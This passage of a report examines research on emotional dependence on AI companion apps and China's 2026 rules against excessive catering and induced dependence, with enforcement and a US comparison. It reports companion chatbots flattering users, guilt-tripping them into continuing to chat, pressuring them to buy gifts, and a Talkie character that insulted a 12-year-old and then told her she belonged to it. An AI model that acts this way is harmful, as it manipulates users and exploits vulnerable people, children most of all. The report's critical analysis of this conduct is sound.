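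There are also reasons to doubt the sample. The survey required at least six months of continuous use, yet 38.6% of respondents said they had used the apps for three months or less. A quarter reported having a doctorate. Answers about income, marital status and favourite app were spread almost evenly across the options, which is odd for volunteers from social media and fan forums. The survey also doesn't clearly separate attachment from dependence, because its attachment score covers both feeling safe with the companion and feeling upset on a day without it.

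In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) distinguished use from dependence. They surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, of whom 168 used AI such as Doubao or DeepSeek for company. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, these users scored about 1.2 points lower than non-users with similar circumstances and an average social network. The gap was wider among people with fewer friends and relatives to turn to.

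The researchers then asked the 168 users whether, for example, they felt unsettled when their usual app was unavailable or found it hard to stop talking to it. Each extra point on this five-point dependence scale went with about 0.75 points more loneliness, even after the researchers allowed for how often people used AI. Using AI for company, by contrast, went with less loneliness. The survey can't show whether dependence makes people lonelier or lonely people become more dependent, and its respondents weren't a random sample of older people in Guangzhou.

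In *Loneliness to consumption intention*, Yao, Tian and Kim (2026) surveyed 393 Chinese adults who used companion apps at least twice a week. They likewise found that loneliness could go with different kinds of use. The lonelier respondents were, the stronger their bond with the AI tended to be, and the more they used it as an escape. The survey was about whether people intended to keep using and paying for the apps, so it can't show whether the apps harmed them.

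Interviews give a better sense of how someone comes to rely on a companion. Lai and Cheon spoke to 16 users of Soul's AI boyfriend, 15 women and one man, and Lai kept a diary of her own chats with it. One woman found it quicker and more convenient than turning to her friends. Another, who had lost her mother, could talk to it about her grief for longer than the people around her could bear. A 22-year-old student said that if she couldn't find someone like her AI boyfriend, she might rather not date at all.

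Yet the same student disliked that he called her "baby" from the start, and was shocked when he once called her by a stranger's name. When another woman told him to slow down, he replied that he was her husband and asked why he couldn't be affectionate. Lai and Cheon call this "fast-food intimacy" and contrast it with *hanxu* (含蓄), a reserve that lets closeness grow gradually. The boyfriend's behaviour shows that a companion can push for attachment without being agreeable. The women made an effort too, reminding him of past conversations and rephrasing messages to get around the content filters. All 16 had used the feature for at least three weeks running, so the interviews leave out people who gave up sooner. They also can't show how common such reliance is or whether the AI changed anyone's standards for a partner.

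Commentators often worry most about children, but the best-known figures on them are hard to interpret. China Daily reported that the China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 students in seven regions between June and August 2025. Over 35% said they chat with AI or share their feelings with it, about half as many as use it for homework. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* gives more alarming results from what appears to be the same survey. More than 20% of the children tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and a similar share preferred chatting only with AI to talking with real people. Relying on AI to think is a different problem from relying on it emotionally. The preference for AI over people is closer to emotional dependence, but the survey can't show whether chatbots caused it.

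Two American studies often come up in this debate. One of them, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. It measured emotional dependence by how much people felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were without it. The study randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different topics, and found no clear overall differences between these conditions. People who chose to chat for longer tended to be lonelier and more dependent, and to socialise less. The random assignment supports conclusions about the effects of voice and topic, but not of time spent chatting, because participants chose how long to talk.

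Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of the persona app Character.AI. In general, people who used the app more intensively reported higher well-being. But those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or disclosed a great deal. They also tended to have smaller social networks, so they may have been worse off before they started, and a one-time survey can't show cause.

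### An hour of chat or ten minutes

*AI陪伴，聊天时间越长就越好吗？* (2026), an article on Huxiu by a writer on companion products, uses two imaginary elderly users to explain why so many of these findings seem to conflict. One talks to an AI for over an hour every day and hates to stop. The other talks for about ten minutes. One day he mentions an old friend he hasn't contacted for years, the AI chats with him about the past, and he suddenly feels like phoning the friend.

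The first user would look better in the company's data because they chat longer, more often and every day. But the short conversation may have improved the second user's life more. The author doesn't conclude that less chat is always better, since the first user may love the long talks and the phone call may achieve nothing. As with XiaoIce's marathon sessions, three hours of chat could mean enjoyment, distress, or just that the user keeps having to explain what they meant. Chat time is therefore no better a measure of harm than of benefit.

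The article suggests also looking at whether the AI understood the user, how the user felt, and what changed in their life over the following months. High scores on these shouldn't make up for serious failures, such as mixing up which of a user's relatives are dead. Companies can raise chat time without improving anything. If a user says goodnight and the AI answers "Leaving so soon? I'd like to talk a little longer", many will stay for a few more turns, some out of interest and others because they find it hard to refuse.

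## What do China's rules forbid, and what happened when they took effect?

Since 15 July 2026, Article 19 of China's Interim Measures (2026) has required providers of companion apps to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, whether by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword. They may not delay the user by continuing the conversation. If saying goodnight counts as asking to leave, this ban seems to cover replies such as "Leaving so soon?"

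The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures with four other government bodies. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) calls the Measures China's first dedicated effort to regulate humanlike AI services.

### Which services the rules cover

The Measures apply to AI services for the public in China that simulate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and that provide sustained emotional interaction. This interaction includes care, companionship and emotional support through text, pictures, sound or video. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt unless they involve sustained emotional interaction.

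The exemption therefore depends on what happens in the conversation, whatever the company calls its product. Cui Hao first asked an AI about his CV and later confided in it. His work assistant may have become a companion, but the Measures don't specify how many messages or days that takes. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute for AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报) for *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) that the key word is "sustained".

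### The ban on excessive catering

Much of Article 8 covers content that Chinese law already restricts, such as pornography and incitement to subversion. Its fifth item, which concerns emotional value, bans "catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, damaging users' real relationships" (过度迎合用户、诱导情感依赖或者沉迷，损害用户真实人际关系), as worded in Economic Information Daily's (经济参考报) *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026).

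The Chinese sentence doesn't make clear how these three parts fit together. In its Japanese translation, the law firm City-Yuwa treats them as a chain in which a provider makes users dependent by catering to them, and this dependence damages their relationships. Just Security reads dependence and damage to relationships as alternatives, either of which would be enough.

The difference would matter to someone like Xiaolin, who gave away her friend's secret. Suppose a chatbot tells her that a real friend would have forgiven her by now, and she never apologises. She may lose the friendship because of that flattery without becoming dependent on the chatbot. The provider has done nothing illegal on City-Yuwa's reading, but it might have broken the law on Just Security's if a regulator thought one reply could be excessive.

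The sixth item forbids emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. An AI boyfriend that acts hurt until the user buys a virtual gift would plausibly break this rule.

Article 10 forbids providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. It also requires them to be able to protect users' privacy and mental health, warn them about overdependence and guide them on emotional boundaries. Goals are hard to prove, though, because a company could aim for long conversations, as XiaoIce's designers did, and deny that it wanted anyone to become dependent.

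Chatbots may still legally comfort users. Article 6 encourages providers to offer companionship to older people, and Article 13 requires providers that notice a user in extreme distress to promptly generate soothing content and encourage the user to seek help.

### Reminders, crises and children

A provider must tell users that they are talking to an AI. If it finds signs of overdependence or addiction, it must repeat this prominently, for example in a pop-up window. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind the user to watch the time.

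These reminders don't force anyone to stop. Someone who talks to a companion for twenty minutes at a time, twelve times a day, spends four hours on it and never triggers the two-hour reminder. Labels may not change much either, since telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't weaken its influence in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

If a user clearly shows an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must step in with help and get in touch with the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers therefore have to ask for these people's contact details when users register.

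The strictest rules protect minors. Providers may not offer them virtual partners, relatives or other intimate relationships. For any other humanlike service, a child under 14 needs a parent's or guardian's consent. Providers must also build a minors' mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. The mode must let guardians receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and limit spending. When a provider identifies a user as a minor, it must switch the user to this mode or take other measures the state prescribes.

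A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a humanlike service or adds features to one. It must also do so after a major technical change, when a risk to national security or the public interest appears, or when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that the assessment exists.

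Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and ask the provider to stop registering new users. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has been harmed. Even the maximum, about $30,000, is small for a company such as ByteDance, so the order to stop is the more serious threat.

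### What changed after the draft

The regulator published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. The final text is stricter in some places and looser in others.

| Subject | Draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction with an AI that simulates a person | The interaction must be sustained; a list of exemptions |
| Catering to users | No mention, but a ban on services that damage social relationships | Ban on excessive catering, tied to dependence and real relationships |
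| Dependence | Providers assess users' emotions and degree of dependence | Providers warn users when they find signs of overdependence |
| Suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation; provider contacts guardian or emergency contact | Provider intervenes with help and contacts guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; consent under 14 for other services |
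| Older users | No simulation of their relatives | Guidance on healthy use and warnings about risks |
| Training on chats | Separate consent for all chat data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information in chats |
| Fines | None specified | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The draft's requirement for human takeover would have obliged companies to keep staff ready to enter private conversations at any hour. Without it, a suicidal user may still be talking to a machine while the provider tries to reach a relative. The final Measures also give older people more freedom by dropping a ban that would have stopped companies from letting a 75-year-old widow talk to an imitation of her husband.

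### The personas disappear

Tencent's assistant Yuanbao (元宝) withdrew its personas on 30 June. On 3 July, Doubao announced that it would withdraw its own on 15 July, and Alibaba's Qwen (千问) sent its users a similar notice with the same withdrawal date, as Southern Metropolis Daily reported in *多平台宣布下线AI对话智能体功能！* (2026). Doubao users could give a persona a name, a role and a voice, including a clone of their own voice. NetEase Cloud Music closed its companion app Miaoshi (妙时) on 14 July and called this a normal business adjustment. Doubao also described its change as a product adjustment.

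The Measures didn't require any of this, since an adult may still have an AI lover. Zhang Linghan thinks the platforms feared personas that began as tools, gained an emotional memory and turned into companions. The platforms had too many personas to check, so they shut off access to be safe. In National Business Daily's (每日经济新闻) *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, said the main causes were the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the risks. In Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University pointed to long-term memory and role-setting, which together make people feel they are talking to someone real.

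Tian Feng, who heads an AI research institute, gave two reasons for the largest platforms to leave. The more persuasive is that a platform hosting whatever characters its users invent may have to answer for all of them. Companies now moving towards paid office tools had little reason to take on that responsibility. Tian also stressed the assessment threshold. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March, far above the 100,000 that trigger an assessment. But a small company launching a companion needs an assessment too, so the threshold alone can't explain why the largest platforms left first.

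On Xiaohongshu, Just Security found people mourning personas that spoke like their dead relatives or partners. Others were angry that a companion they had talked to daily for two years and come to see as a lover would vanish within days. Some parents whose small children used companions heavily were relieved. Southern Metropolis Daily also saw many comments from people who said they were heartbroken. Doubao told users they could not view or recover their personas' data in the app after 15 October. The Measures give users a right to copy their chat records, but a copy does not let them continue the relationship.

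ByteDance directed Doubao's users to its companion app Maoxiang. Under Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July, the app "may" require age checks, according to Just Security. Users could enter minors' mode by admitting they were underage, and otherwise they or a guardian had to turn it on. A child who gave an adult's phone number or identity number might never enter this mode. It left only four personas, including a physics teacher and a tutor in classical Chinese.

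The withdrawals also left the assistants themselves available. Dudu could still give DeepSeek a new persona in September, and the seven-year-old who confides in Doubao was still doing so in October. The law requires his parents' consent only if his chats amount to sustained emotional interaction.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Regulators began acting against companion apps before the Measures took effect. In April and May, reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily tested several apps and found that they could skip the youth mode with one tap and that some apps charged users to unlock intimate scenes. The internet regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district then had one of the apps, EchoMe, removed from app stores for changes. By late June, Shanghai's regulator had removed more than 14,000 personas that broke existing rules.

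On 15 July the reporters went back to another app, Miaowu Xiaoshouji (喵呜小手机). *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026) reports that the app had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including a 16-year-old girl, and a story about dating one's younger sister. Five days later the national regulator announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online. Its targets included AI apps whose characters produce suggestive or vulgar content, and inspectors were to check whether minors' modes worked. On 2 September the regulator publicised the second phase of a separate campaign against abuses of AI applications.

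Both campaigns are broader than the Measures, and the offences reported at Miaowu Xiaoshouji concern sexual content and children. Such content is much easier to prove than excessive catering, because an inspector can take a screenshot of it, while proving dependence would require months of one person's private conversations.

In early December Apple removed Talkie, MiniMax's companion app for users abroad, from its App Store worldwide. Lei Keji's *苹果紧急出手，超5000万下载量的AI聊天软件，竟把12岁女孩骂哭了* (2026) reports that Apple acted over sexual content, after journalists in Britain and Australia sent it their evidence. In one case they found, a 12-year-old girl asked a character called Max for the worst insults it knew. Max told her she was useless and would never amount to anything. When she said she was crying, it apologised, told her she was beautiful and said she belonged to it. Her mother thought the exchange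 resembled an abusive relationship. Apple made this decision itself and was not enforcing the Measures, which cover only services for the public in China.

### The case for the rules and the objections

The Talkie conversation helps explain why some Chinese lawyers want to regulate relationships as well as content. A filter might have caught Max's insults, but it would probably have allowed the apology and the compliments. Chen Zihan of Beijing Institute of Technology argues in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (Legal Daily, 2026) that a conversation can be manipulative as a whole even if each message is acceptable. Earlier Chinese laws dealt first with data and algorithms and later with content. Chen says the Measures begin a third stage, the governance of relationships (关系治理).

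Chen mainly argues that a voluntary choice may not be an autonomous one. Someone may freely open a companion app every night while losing the ability to do without it. But Chen also wants to limit well-meant interference. Chen supports a flat ban for children, but thinks adults should get reminders, more control and an easy way to leave, without anyone forcing them to.

Dong Bihui makes a simpler case in Zhejiang Daily's *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (2026), arguing that people who only hear what they want to hear end up isolated. This resembles Liu and Chen's complaint about the perfect mirror. Chen Liang, dean of an AI law school in Chongqing, expects the Measures to push companies away from maximising immersion and towards healthier products. That may happen, but so far the largest platforms have responded by leaving this part of the business.

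Critics mostly accept the rules' aim but doubt that the rules can achieve it. Zhang Ying (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, asks whether it makes sense to regulate by type of service when general chatbots such as ChatGPT can also make people dependent. Just Security raises the same problem and adds that the safety assessment has no separate category for dependence and covers it only indirectly, for example through data on how long people use the service. Zhang Linghan says companies have no measurable standard for judging when they are inducing addiction or when a user's mood calls for human help. Xue Jun notes that people disagree about what counts as emotion.

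Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), legal scholars at Xiamen University, submitted their article in February, when only the draft existed. They find the draft's core concepts poorly defined, the position of the regulated parties unclear and the criterion for vulnerable users too narrow. The Measures single out minors and older people, so a 30-year-old with severe depression gets special treatment only once there are signs of a crisis. Dong and Wang propose taking users' mental condition into account, along with a general definition followed by a list of examples, separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and risk tests in advance. The final text partly addresses their complaint about definitions by listing exemptions.

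Phoebe Zhang raises a different objection in the South China Morning Post article *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* (2026), urging policymakers to find ways to support people who seek social comfort. Better warnings on a chatbot wouldn't help A-Liang, who avoided doctors, or Cai, who hoped to cut down on paid therapy.

### The comparison with the United States

Xin Yanyan of Fudan University defends the Chinese approach in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), which compares the draft with laws in New York and California. According to Xin, American lawmakers treat AI as a neutral tool, leave users to decide how intimate to become with it and bear the consequences, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese regulators, Xin says, assume that users are vulnerable and believe artificial intimacy also affects their other relationships. *我们还是理性人吗？* ("Are we still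 rational agents?", 2026), a later Fudan report by Xin and colleagues, covers the American rules.

California's law largely fits this description. Companion services must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have procedures to prevent suicide and self-harm content. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. But some American lawmakers have gone beyond preventing extremes, at least for children. Laws in Oregon and Washington, which take effect on 1 January 2027, also ban some manipulative tactics aimed at minors, such as messages in which the chatbot acts as if the user were abandoning it.

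The contrast is clearer for adults, because the United States has no dedicated law against making them dependent on a companion. But the Chinese ban is hard to apply, and under the Measures adults mostly just get notices. A 30-year-old in Shanghai who talks to an AI lover until morning would get a reminder every two hours. California's law would not require any reminders for an adult, and neither law would make the conversation stop.
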